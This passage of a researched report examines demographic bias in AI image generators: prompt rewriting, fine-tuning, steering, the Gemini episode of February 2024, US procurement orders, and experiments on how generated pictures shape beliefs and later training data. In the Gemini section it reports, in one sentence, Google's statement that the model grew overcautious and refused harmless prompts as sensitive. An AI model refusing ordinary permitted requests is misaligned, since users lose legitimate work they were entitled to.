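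OpenAI tuned the instructions for this step after finding that early users' pictures showed mostly white, young women. On an internal test of how well the rewritten prompts met its guidelines, the system scored 60.8 before the tuning and 64.0 after. Adding a second language model, fine-tuned to revise the prompts again, raised the score to 77.1. The scores only have meaning relative to each other. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version because of speed and user experience, although it had tested a much stronger correction.

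Rewriting can also change things the user didn't want changed. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human features to things that weren't human. Describing one person's race can also affect how another person looks. One prompt described a male guitarist beside a woman playing the violin, whose race wasn't stated. When the guitarist was described as Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but describing him as African had no such effect.

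The rewriter also has to predict the image generator's bias. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) tested several language models in this role. In pictures of people at work, the share of people of colour rose from 25% to about 55% with most of the rewriters. ChatGPT and Claude did well because they described visible features instead of just adding the word "diverse". But none of the rewriters predicted that "an emotional person" would produce mostly women, so they varied age and ethnicity and did little about gender.

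Some newer image generators have a built-in step that rewrites the user's prompt, and the instructions for that step can affect who appears even when fairness isn't their purpose. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025) reproduces the default instructions of the image model SANA 1.5, which ask for more visual detail. In one example from those instructions, "a busy city street" becomes a street with a diverse crowd.

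### Training on examples and preferences

Language models get most of their corrections in post-training. If the example stories, or the stories that raters prefer, happen to include more women, the model will write about more women, even if no instructions mention gender.

Chen and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, before this kind of training was common. Men were the main characters in 82% of GPT-2 XL's stories, whereas the two newer models wrote mostly about women. They see this contrast as support for their view that post-training caused the surplus of women.

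The comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-2 XL differs from GPT-4o in several ways that could affect who appears in the stories. It is far smaller, was trained on older and different text, and can't reliably follow an instruction to write a story. Gadhia and colleagues ran a fairer test by following one model, OLMo 3, through its training. They found an increase in female characters, which makes Chen and colleagues' explanation more plausible. Their result still doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google added women deliberately or as a side effect of training for something else.

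### Retraining towards a target

Developers can also fine-tune an image generator, meaning train it further, until its pictures match a chosen mix. Suppose the target is equal numbers of women and men:

1. The model generates a batch of engineers, say 18 men and 2 women.
2. A classifier labels each face, and the software works out that eight of the men would have to be women to meet the target.
3. Training adjusts the model so that the classifier would label those eight pictures as women, with a penalty for changing the rest of the picture too much.
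4. The process repeats with new batches and other jobs.

The adjustment can be small. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) mention a version that uses soft tokens, sets of numbers that act like extra words in the prompt but don't correspond to real words.

This method sets the target directly, so it can correct imbalances in either direction, adding women to images of engineers and men to images of nurses. But the result may hold only under the conditions used in training. The retrained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that Kim and colleagues tested, for example, lost its gender balance when they changed the guidance scale. Also, if the classifier relies on long hair or make-up to recognise women, the model can most easily meet the target by adding these features, which would improve representation but make the women look more stereotyped.

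### Steering during generation

Fair Diffusion, a method that Friedrich and colleagues developed for Stable Diffusion, leaves the model as it is and changes the sampling. It adds another term to the guided noise estimate at each step:

steered estimate = guided estimate + s × (estimate for "female person" − estimate for "male person")

The number s sets the strength of the steering, and reversing its sign steers the pictures towards men. When the software recognises a job in the prompt, it picks a direction at random for each picture, using probabilities set by the operator. If each direction has a 50% chance and the steering always works, about half of the engineers will be women, whatever the model would have produced otherwise.

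The steering may not always work. If an operator steers half the pictures towards women and half towards men, but only 80% of those steered towards women come out as intended and all of those steered towards men do, 40% of the pictures will show women. The operator would have to steer 62.5% of all pictures towards women to reach half. The software also can't correct pictures of a job it doesn't recognise in the prompt. Raza and colleagues note that badly set controls of this general kind can lower picture quality, reduce variety or overshoot the target.

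Someone has to choose the target for both steering and retraining, and neither method helps much when people disagree about what that target should be.

### Asking for diversity

Users can't usually retrain or steer a commercial model, but they can add instructions to the prompt. Raza and colleagues tested this on five image models and five jobs. They compared plain prompts, such as "A software engineer coding at a laptop in an office", with versions that added a request. The request was to show one person, ensure diversity of gender and ethnicity "across the batch" and avoid stereotypes. They made ten pictures with each prompt and labelled them by hand.

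| Model | Women, software engineers | White people, software engineers | Women, nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 60% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 30% → 29% |
| Imagen 4 | 0% → 90% | 100% → 10% | 100% → 40% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0% → 43% | 70% → 33% | 100% → 100% |
| SDXL Turbo | 0% → 30% | 30% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Grok 2 | 0% → 100% | 90% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

Grok 2 went from showing ten male engineers to ten female ones, and from nearly all white to none white. SDXL Turbo's engineers all became Black. Only FLUX.1-dev produced something like a mix of both genders and races.

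The instruction mostly added women rather than men. In eight of the 25 combinations of model and job, the plain prompt produced no women, and the instruction added some in all eight. In seven others, the plain prompt produced only women, and six of those still showed only women with the instruction. The word "diversity" seems to have led the models to produce women and people of colour, even for nurses, where adding men would have made the pictures more diverse.

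The wording may explain some of the overshooting. Raza and colleagues' sample code requests one picture at a time, so the model has no access to the rest of the batch it is supposed to balance. A single portrait can look diverse only by showing someone other than the expected person, and doing that ten times in a row replaces one uniform set with another. Picking a gender at random for each request would avoid this.

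Pictures of groups don't have the same problem, because one picture can include several kinds of people. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) found that GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 produced a better gender balance in pictures of software teams than in pictures of a single software engineer. GPT Image 2's team pictures had no significant skew toward men, while Imagen 4's still had a modest one. Most of the teams also had a range of skin tones.

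Ten pictures per prompt is a very small sample. Even if all ten show women, the model's true share of women could be about 70%, and some of the smaller changes, such as DALL·E 3's nurses, can't be distinguished from chance. The race figures also leave out everyone who wasn't labelled Asian, Black or white. The important result is the changes from none to nearly all, which are too large to be chance. An instruction that names the person wanted, such as "a woman engineer", gives far more predictable results.

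### Why the order of the jobs survives

Some corrections push every job in the same direction, while others replace the model's choice with one made elsewhere. The difference matters for stereotypes. This invented example starts with a model that shows women as 5% of engineers and 95% of nurses:

| Correction | Women among engineers | Women among nurses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% |
| Multiply the odds of a woman by 9 | 32% | 99% |
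| Choose gender by coin toss for half the pictures | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| Choose gender by coin toss for every picture | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the odds that a picture shows a woman by the same factor for every job leaves the order of the jobs and the odds ratios between them unchanged. Women are now about a third of the engineers, but anyone who sees enough pictures can still learn to associate nursing with women. Choosing the gender by coin toss in half the pictures narrows the gap between jobs but keeps their order. Only the last correction removes the link between gender and job, because it ignores the job when setting the gender.

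Post-training appears mainly to shift a model's output toward one group, while leaving the relative differences between jobs largely in place. The ten language models that Chen and colleagues tested wrote mostly about women but still ranked jobs from most male to most female much as people do. The diversity instruction had a similar effect in most of the image models. Prompt rewriting could make gender independent of the job if the software drew each gender from a fixed distribution. If a language model chooses what to add, its own associations can influence the choice.

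### Correcting how people look

Assigning gender at random, even in equal proportions, determines only who appears in an image. When the software adds "woman" to a prompt, the model still portrays her using what it learned from pictures and text about women in that job. For example, DALL·E 3 produced a nearly even split of women and men in Weinmann and colleagues' test, but also the largest differences in how it presented them.

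OpenAI separately corrected one aspect of presentation. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, most noticeably of women. OpenAI added a classifier that checks each finished picture. If the classifier flags a picture, the system generates another, steering away from the features that triggered the flag. On prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the rate of suggestive pictures fell to 0.7%.

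Correcting how a model depicts people can also change how often it depicts them. Women appeared in a disproportionate share of the sexual images that OpenAI's filters removed from its training data, so strict filtering made the model less likely to show women. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and used narrower ones for the worst material, which reduced this effect.

No comparable classifier detects pictures in which a woman engineer smiles at the camera while her male colleague reads a blueprint. Each picture is harmless on its own, and the pattern is visible only across many of them. A correction would have to compare sets of pictures of women and men in the same job and adjust poses, tools and tasks as well as faces.

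### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known failed correction was Google's. In early February 2024, the company added image generation to its Gemini app, using a model called Imagen 2. About three weeks later, it stopped the app from generating people. Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

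Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. According to Raghavan, the tuning didn't allow for requests that clearly shouldn't show a range, such as requests for people in a particular historical setting. He wrote that the model also became much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that.

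Google's immediate fix was to switch off pictures of people, and it promised extensive testing before turning them back on. Raghavan didn't explain whether the tuning had changed the model itself or the prompts it received, so it is hard to know why it failed to allow for exceptions. The failure is consistent with a correction that treats every prompt alike. Neither "a football player" nor a request for an eighteenth-century American politician mentions ethnicity, but the historical request mostly implies it.

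Gemini's later image models do generate people. Whatever Google changed after 2024, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced mostly white women when Balestri used it in early 2026, rather than the range of people that the original tuning was meant to provide.

### Objections to the corrections

Critics of these corrections argue that they distort history or fact. They are plainly right about historical figures, and Google agreed, but a model can vary the people in open-ended prompts and still get history right. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) includes a test of prompts with only one reasonable answer, such as "the founding fathers". The people shown matched expectations 97% of the time with GPT-4o's image generator and 92% with DALL·E 3, even though GPT-4o's generator also showed more variety when the prompt left race and gender open.

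The objection is harder to judge for an ordinary engineer. No single picture of an invented engineer is false, but a large set can misrepresent the profession, even when the model is uncorrected. Stable Diffusion showed a smaller share of women among programmers than the US workforce has, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have to add some. Gemini 2.5's text was inaccurate in the other direction, since most of its engineers were women. Accuracy is therefore a reason to correct some models more and others less, but not to leave them all uncorrected.

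Other critics complain that corrections hide a stereotype without removing it. Chen and colleagues' results support this, since the ranking of the jobs persisted despite a large increase in women. They also worry that the surplus of women could create a new stereotype that women dominate jobs they don't dominate in reality.

One reply is that people see the pictures and stories, not the ranking. A girl who reads ten stories about engineers and finds women engineers in seven of them still sees women in that job, even if the nurses in other stories are always women. This is a fair point about role models, but it doesn't help with requests that the correction fails to reach. If the association is still in the model, it can return when the wording changes or when someone runs the model without the rewriting step. The objection is therefore stronger against corrections outside the model than against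 retraining, though the guidance results show that retraining isn't immune.

### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump made the first of these objections purchasing policy. His executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the harms of diversity, equity and inclusion. It cites an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and attributes the changes to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. Google's own explanation was narrower. The company said it had wanted variety and had failed to make exceptions.

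The order applies only to federal agencies' purchases, and it lets them buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing such judgements, for example by publishing the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. A developer that openly instructs its model to vary the gender of invented engineers might therefore comply, though the order doesn't address that case.

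The order defines its subject as models that produce natural-language answers, although its main example concerns pictures. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo issued in December 2025, Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies to also use the guidance for image generators "where practicable". The memo requires the principles in new contracts for language models and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement rules. Vendors must supply documents such as a model card and a way to report bad outputs, and agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

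Neither document sets a baseline for the race and gender of invented people. An agency checking whether the engineers a model depicts are "neutral" would have no guidance on whether to compare them with the workforce, an even split or the model's uncorrected output. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

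The order was still in force in late October 2026, but agencies had begun to word its requirements differently. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns*). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the version that took effect on 19 October, which mostly drops that phrase and the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately. They have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, and the government can test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their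 use at any time.

The Pentagon kept closer to the original wording. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that in a memo of 20 October it called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and gave buyers templates for writing the principles into contracts. It is unknown how much any of this has changed the models that the public uses. A company could build a separate version for the government, or apply one policy to everyone because that is cheaper.

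### What developers disclose about defaults

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on its own defaults. In its March 2025 addendum, it compared DALL·E 3 with GPT-4o's image generator on prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", generating 20 pictures for each:

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men, pictures of one person | 86% | 79% |
| Men, pictures of groups | 61% | 56% |
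| White people, pictures of one person | 90% | 67% |
| Black people, pictures of one person | 0% | 19% |
| Prompts for one person that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Average gender entropy, pictures of one person | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Race changed much more than gender. More than half of the GPT-4o prompts for one person still gave the same gender in all 20 pictures. The entropy figures also show that women were concentrated in certain prompts. If every prompt had produced 21% women, the average entropy would have been about 0.74, not 0.27. Gender in GPT-4o's pictures still depended largely on the kind of person requested, which is how a stereotype would appear in such a test. However, OpenAI didn't publish the results for each job in the addendum.

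The DALL·E 3 figures seem to conflict with other evidence. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the system tended to show women by default, and Hammad and Sowah found that it showed mostly women in nearly every job. Different prompts may partly explain the conflict. OpenAI could also have changed the rewriting instructions between the tests, since that doesn't require a new image model. The figures weaken the impression from independent audits that OpenAI's generators went from showing mostly women to showing mostly men, because the older system showed more men on identical prompts.

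OpenAI declined to name a correct balance. It wanted the model to fill in missing details with "a relevant range of possibilities" instead of always using the most common group. It hoped eventually to adapt pictures to the user's location and acknowledged, as it had in 2023, that its choices might not match the population of any particular place. It also planned to add more diverse examples to post-training.

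OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, contain tests for sexual, violent and other prohibited content but no evaluation of who appears by default. Neither card includes a reason for the omission. It followed the procurement order, but that isn't evidence that the order caused it. Nobody outside the company can tell from these documents whether the 79% figure has changed.

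According to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, specialist teams separate from the model's developers designed and ran evaluations that covered representation. Google DeepMind makes a similar statement about Nano Banana 2, a later image model. In Contreras's benchmark, however, Imagen 4 showed almost only men in stereotypically male jobs. A developer can test for representation and still release a model that strongly defaults to one group, particularly if it hasn't committed to a target.

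## How people and retraining feed stereotypes back

People who see many of a model's skewed pictures of engineers may change their idea of what an engineer looks like, and the pictures they publish may end up in the training data of later models. Stereotypes grow in this way only if generated content affects what people believe, choose or publish, and the published content then makes new models more skewed. Experiments have found effects on people, though not in every test. There is less evidence on retraining, and a simple calculation shows that training on generated pictures doesn't by itself make a model more stereotyped.

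### What people believe after seeing pictures

Some of the evidence comes from an image search experiment that Guilbeault and other researchers published in *Nature* in 2024, in which some participants worked with online images and others with text. Participants then sorted words into gender categories as quickly as they could, and repeated the test three days later. PetaPixel's *Google Image Search Results are ‘Amplifying Gender Stereotypes’* (2024) reports that the image group showed much stronger gender stereotypes than the text group, even after three days. Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes* reports that people who read biased text, or saw no biased content, did not show this lasting increase. The effect was therefore not purely momentary, but the experiment was much shorter than the years over which people form their idea of a profession.

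AlDahoul and colleagues tested AI-generated pictures in four preregistered survey experiments with US participants. In the experiment on gender, participants looked at six pictures of accountants, mathematics scientists or tailors, then estimated what percentage of US workers in that job are men. Some saw six men generated by SDXL, while others saw three men and three women generated by a version of SDXL that the researchers had rebalanced. A separate group of 135 people answered without seeing pictures.

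Compared with that group, people estimated a higher share of men after seeing six men and a lower share after seeing the mixed set. In the experiment on race, a varied set of chefs, dietitians or journalists lowered estimates of how many are white, but an all-white set didn't raise them significantly. In the other two experiments, on beards among Middle Eastern men and head coverings among Middle Eastern women, uniform pictures raised the estimates and varied pictures lowered them.

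The all-male sets were realistic. Based on the shares AlDahoul and colleagues measured in SDXL's output, six pictures of a mathematics scientist would all show men about 77% of the time, but six pictures of a chef would all show white people only about 5% of the time.

The experiments are weaker evidence of a lasting change in belief. Participants gave their estimates right after seeing the pictures, so some may have treated the six faces as a hint about the right answer. AlDahoul and colleagues show the effect sizes only in charts. They also count a lower estimate of men's share as less biased, even if it isn't more accurate.

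### Associations between men and brilliance

Pictures might also affect associations that people don't express when asked for an estimate. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on the association between men and exceptional intelligence, with 1,881 US adults. Participants were told they were evaluating a new image generator, then picked prompts from a list and saw four SDXL pictures for each. The prompts included six stereotypically male jobs, such as engineer, physicist and software developer, and six stereotypically female jobs, such as nurse and librarian. The researchers controlled how many of the four pictures showed women.

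Participants then took an implicit association test, in which they sorted words with two keys. Someone who associates brilliance with men tends to be faster when words for men and words such as "genius" share a key. A score of 0 means no difference in speed, and a positive score means a stronger link between men and brilliance.

| Pictures for each job | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
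|---|---|---|---|
| None, objects such as books only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| None, association test only | | 0.18 | |
| All four match the stereotype | 0.18 | | |
| At least three match it | 0.15 | | |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| All four contradict it | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures didn't strengthen the association. Sim and colleagues suggest that a few minutes of exposure may not be enough to change a bias that is already strong. Balanced pictures had no significant effect either.

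Compared with pictures of objects, pictures that contradicted the stereotype lowered the score by 0.29 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second, while in the third the score was 0.08 higher. The reduction in the second experiment was not statistically significant, although the score was significantly lower than that of people who had seen no pictures. A simple average of the three results is a reduction of about 0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.12, so the true effect could be zero and is probably small if it exists.

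These results don't necessarily conflict with AlDahoul and colleagues' findings. Six pictures of male accountants give viewers a direct clue to how many accountants are men, but little information about whether men are brilliant. Sim and colleagues also found no change in participants' stated beliefs about gender and intelligence. In all three experiments, participants took the association test immediately after seeing the pictures. Some participants from the first experiment repeated it about ten weeks later, but the details are in an appendix, and the main findings concern the immediate effect.

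In the second experiment, more frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist views, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.21. Repeated exposure might slowly make people's views more sexist, but people who already hold those views may use the tools more.

### Learning a bias from a model

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a bias from people to a model and back to other people. The task had nothing to do with jobs, which made it possible to know the right answer:

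1. Fifty people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image classifier on those answers. It chose "sad" 65% of the time.
3. A new group of people gave their own answer to each question, then saw the classifier's answer. Their rate of "sad" answers rose from 50% before they worked with the classifier to 61% in the last block of questions.

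When people saw answers from other people instead, their bias didn't grow. Part of the difference came from the classifier's more extreme answers, and part from how people treated advice they believed came from AI.

A further test suggests why the classifier exaggerated the bias. Glickman and Sharot trained it on nearly perfect answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", and it reproduced that tilt. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time. When the picture doesn't help a model predict the right answer, the model makes the fewest errors by always choosing the more common one. An occupation prompt presents a similar problem because the word "engineer" doesn't specify a gender, though a model that samples its outputs can still return a mix of genders.

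Glickman and Sharot then asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of a financial manager, and 85% of the results were white men. Participants looked at real photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man more often after seeing some of the generated pictures than before. Participants who saw abstract fractal patterns instead showed no significant increase. The experiment had only 100 participants and tested one job, but unlike the test of men and brilliance, it measured the association that the pictures showed.

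### What people choose to use

A changed belief affects later models only if it changes what people put online. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, come closest to measuring this. They collected 1,110 pictures from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva in 2024 and found more stereotypical than counter-stereotypical ones. They also ran five preregistered experiments in which 2,994 US adults chose between generated pictures. People were more likely to pick a stereotypical picture when the set contained more of them. Both the range of pictures offered and people's existing beliefs influenced their choices.

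The share of women in published pictures depends on both what a generator offers and what people pick. Suppose a generator offers pictures of four engineers, three men and one woman, and each person publishes one. If people pick at random, 25% of the published pictures will show a woman. If they are twice as likely to pick any given picture of a woman as one of a man, the share rises to 40%. If they are half as likely, it falls to 14%. People's choices can therefore reduce the skew or increase it, but people can't pick a woman if the generator offers only men.

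Telling people about the problem had a limited effect. Gao and colleagues found that awareness of stereotypes could lead people to avoid pictures with a harmful stereotype, but it didn't make them choose fewer pictures with stereotypes they considered harmless. Many users might consider a picture of a male engineer harmless, since no single such picture looks objectionable.

In their third experiment, Sim and colleagues asked people which policy an image generator should follow, and 44% preferred the real proportions of women and men in each job, while 32% preferred equal numbers. Only 4% wanted pictures that went against the existing imbalance, the kind that had reduced the association between men and brilliance in the first experiment. Another 1% wanted exaggerated differences, and the rest said it didn't matter. Women's most common choice moved from real proportions to equal numbers after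 they had seen balanced or counter-stereotypical pictures. Men mostly preferred real proportions whatever they had seen.

### Fair pictures and attractive pictures

People also choose pictures for reasons unrelated to fairness. For *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) built a website where visitors compared two randomly chosen models' pictures of people at work. Visitors saw up to four pictures from each model and voted separately on bias, image quality and how well the pictures matched the prompt. Over one month, the site collected votes on 459 pairs of picture sets.

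Klassert and colleagues converted the votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often model A will beat model B:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

| Model | Rating for bias (higher is better) | Rating for image quality | White faces, English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 1,114 | 868 | 43% |
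| Midjourney 6.1 | 1,024 | 1,042 | 70% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 1,010 | 971 | 68% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 952 | 1,176 | 87% |
| Playground 2.5 | 900 | 943 | 91% |

DALL·E 3 had the best rating for bias and the worst for image quality. Its ratings imply that it would beat Playground 2.5 on bias 77% of the time but lose to FLUX.1-dev on quality 85% of the time. If people publish the best-looking images, the images that reach the web may come from models with less varied output.

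The votes on bias follow the racial mix more closely than the gender mix. The ranking by votes is almost the same as the ranking by share of white faces, but FLUX.1-dev came fourth even though its share of women was close to half for direct English prompts. Five models are too few to establish the reason. The ratings are also rough, because each pair of models was compared fewer than 50 times on average and four pictures don't reliably show a model's overall mix.

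The meaning of a vote is also uncertain, because Klassert and colleagues define bias by how well the mix of gender and ethnicity fits society's expectations. A voter could have preferred equal shares or a set that resembled the real workforce. The difference between these two standards matters for their own measurements. Across the five models, women were 26% of the people in technical and engineering jobs for English prompts and 34% for German ones. With German prompts, four of the five models showed a smaller majority of men in these jobs than German employment statistics do. However, some of the German prompts used feminine job titles, which probably raised the share of women.

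### Whether people notice

People can discount a skewed set of pictures only if they realise it is skewed. Messingschlager and Appel showed pictures to 495 people and told some that AI had made them and others that humans had. Pictures of college students seemed less biased to people who thought AI had made them. There was no such difference for pictures of older people, but those pictures caused more moral outrage when people believed AI had made them. An AI label can make viewers less suspicious or more critical, depending on who is in the picture. The experiment didn't test whether viewers notice that nearly all the engineers in a model's pictures are men.

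Labeling pictures as AI-generated may also do little to limit their effect. In AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments, estimates didn't differ significantly between people who thought the pictures came from AI and people who thought an artist had made them. The researchers chose sample sizes to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller one.

People can also misjudge how much a model has influenced them. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, with help from an accurate algorithm, a noisy one and one that overstated the figure by about 25 percentage points. The biased algorithm shifted participants' own estimates by about 2 points. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally.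 The accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate, so learning from a model isn't harmful in itself.

### Career interest

None of these experiments measured whether pictures changed anyone's interest in a technical career. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that stereotyped pictures could discourage people, and cite research on how seeing women in science roles in the media can motivate girls. Sim and colleagues cite evidence that fewer women and racial minorities stay in fields where people believe success requires brilliance. Both arguments are plausible, but each combines a measured effect on adults' estimates or associations with separate research on careers.

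Sim and colleagues describe the nearest evidence, a 2022 study by Vlasceanu and Amodio in which people who saw stereotyped image search results favoured men more in hiring decisions than people who saw less stereotyped ones. This bias could affect women's careers without changing their interests. To test effects on career interest, researchers would need to show students different mixes of AI-generated scientists over months and record which courses they later chose.

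### A worked example of retraining

A model could learn from generated pictures even if people publish them without changing the mix. As an invented example, suppose that women are 25% of the engineers in real pictures, and that a model always shows a share of women 10 percentage points lower than the share in its training data. Suppose also that each new model is trained on half real pictures and half pictures from the previous model.

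The original model trains on real pictures only and produces 15% women. The next training mix averages 25% and 15%, which gives 20%:

| Model | Women in its training mix | Women in its output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 15% |
| Second | 20% | 10% |
| Third | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Fourth | 16.25% | 6.25% |
| After many rounds | 15% | 5% |

The decline slows because the real pictures keep pulling the mix back towards 25%. In general, if g is the generated share of the data and k is the number of points by which the model amplifies the imbalance, the mix settles at:

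settled share = real share − k × g / (1 − g)

With g at 0.5 and k at 10, the mix settles at 25 − 10 = 15%. If only a tenth of the data were generated, the mix would settle at about 24% and the output at 14%. If 60% were generated, the output would fall to zero.

If the model doesn't amplify the imbalance, k is zero. When 25% of the people in its training pictures are women, the same is true of the pictures it generates, so adding those to the data doesn't change the share. Retraining alone therefore doesn't cause a drift towards men. If no real pictures remained, random variation could build up over many rounds, but in either direction.

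The size of the drift also depends on how the model amplifies the imbalance. A constant loss of 10 percentage points becomes implausible as women's share approaches zero. If the model instead cuts the odds of depicting a woman by the same proportion each time, starting with the same drop from 25% to 15%, the mix settles at about 17.6% women and the output at about 10%.

Captions make an even larger difference. Seshadri and colleagues found that women made up 10% of the engineers Stable Diffusion generated, which matched their share in training images whose captions didn't mention gender. Their share across all captions was 25%. Suppose people post the generated pictures with the caption "engineer", and these make up half of the new training set. Women's share of all the engineers would fall to 17.5%, but their share under captions that don't mention gender would stay at 10%. A model that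 learns from those captions would still show 10%, so the apparent amplification wouldn't grow from one model to the next. Guidance could cause a continuing drift, because it can push each model's output away from even the share in images with matching captions.

### Experiments on retraining

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested what happens when generated pictures replace real ones in training data. They started with about 2.8 million captioned pictures from the web and used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make a new picture from each caption. They then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the real pictures and trained CLIP-style models on each mixture, three times per setting.

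The results varied by group and test, and half of the comparisons showed no clear trend. As the generated share rose, the gap between women and men narrowed in one test of how well the models found the right picture for a caption. The gap between age groups widened, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed about the same.

They also trained two models, ClipCap and a standard transformer, to write captions for pictures, using a smaller dataset. To measure bias, they hid words such as "woman" in the captions and tested how easily software could still guess the person's gender or skin tone. The scores below show how much easier this was than with the original human captions, so a higher score means more amplification:

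| Generated pictures in training | Gender, ClipCap | Gender, transformer | Skin tone, ClipCap | Skin tone, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 3.9 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| All | 3.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Only skin-tone bias in ClipCap shows a fairly clear rise. In the transformer, gender bias doubled when a few of the training pictures were generated, but fell below its starting point when all of them were.

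Chen, Hirota and colleagues offer two explanations. The real pictures were already skewed, with more than twice as many men as women in one test set, so replacing them with other skewed pictures may not have changed much. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also tended to blur faces in pictures of several people, which may have hidden clues to gender and age. Newer generators draw faces better, so any benefit from blurring may not last.

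Chen, Hirota and colleagues generated their pictures from the original captions, which probably also matters. This may have left out much of the skew that appears when someone simply asks for an engineer. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, amplification nearly disappeared when Stable Diffusion worked from its training captions instead of short occupation prompts.

Their experiment also covers only one round of training, and the models trained on the generated pictures matched or described pictures instead of creating them. It therefore tests whether generated data can affect a later model's bias, but not whether the bias grows from one image generator to the next. Chen, Hirota and colleagues cite research by Taori and Hashimoto, which found that repeatedly adding a model's output to later training data could worsen a dataset's biases. The two findings are compatible, since the worked example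 also leads to a worse imbalance under some conditions and no change under others.

### How selection could weaken or reverse the effect

Developers and users both affect which generated pictures enter the next training set. These scenarios use the same invented model, which always shows 10 points fewer women than its training data:

| What happens to the generated pictures | Women in the settled mix | Women in the output |
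|---|---|---|
| They make up half of the data | 15% | 5% |
| A filter then removes half of them | 20% | 10% |
| People are half as likely to publish a woman as a man | 13% | 3% |
| People are twice as likely to publish a woman as a man | 27% | 17% |
| Developers select them so that half show women | 37.5% | 27.5% |

In the last two cases, the mix contains more women than the real pictures do, so adding generated data reduces the original imbalance. The model's amplification hasn't changed, because its output still has 10 percentage points fewer women than its training data.

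A filter meant to remove generated pictures might keep a larger proportion of them than of real ones if it relies on CLIP scores. Chen, Hirota and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion's pictures match their captions especially well by CLIP's measure, because the generator itself uses CLIP. They didn't test this.

One recommendation is to filter datasets for bias whether or not they contain generated pictures, because real pictures can be just as skewed. Developers would also need to check that captions don't mention gender more often for women than for men.

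### Released models

Generated pictures are now common enough for this to matter. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate of 15 billion AI-generated images online, more than the number of picture-caption pairs in CommonPool. But that estimate doesn't measure how many of these images developers collect, how many remain after filtering or how many show people at work.

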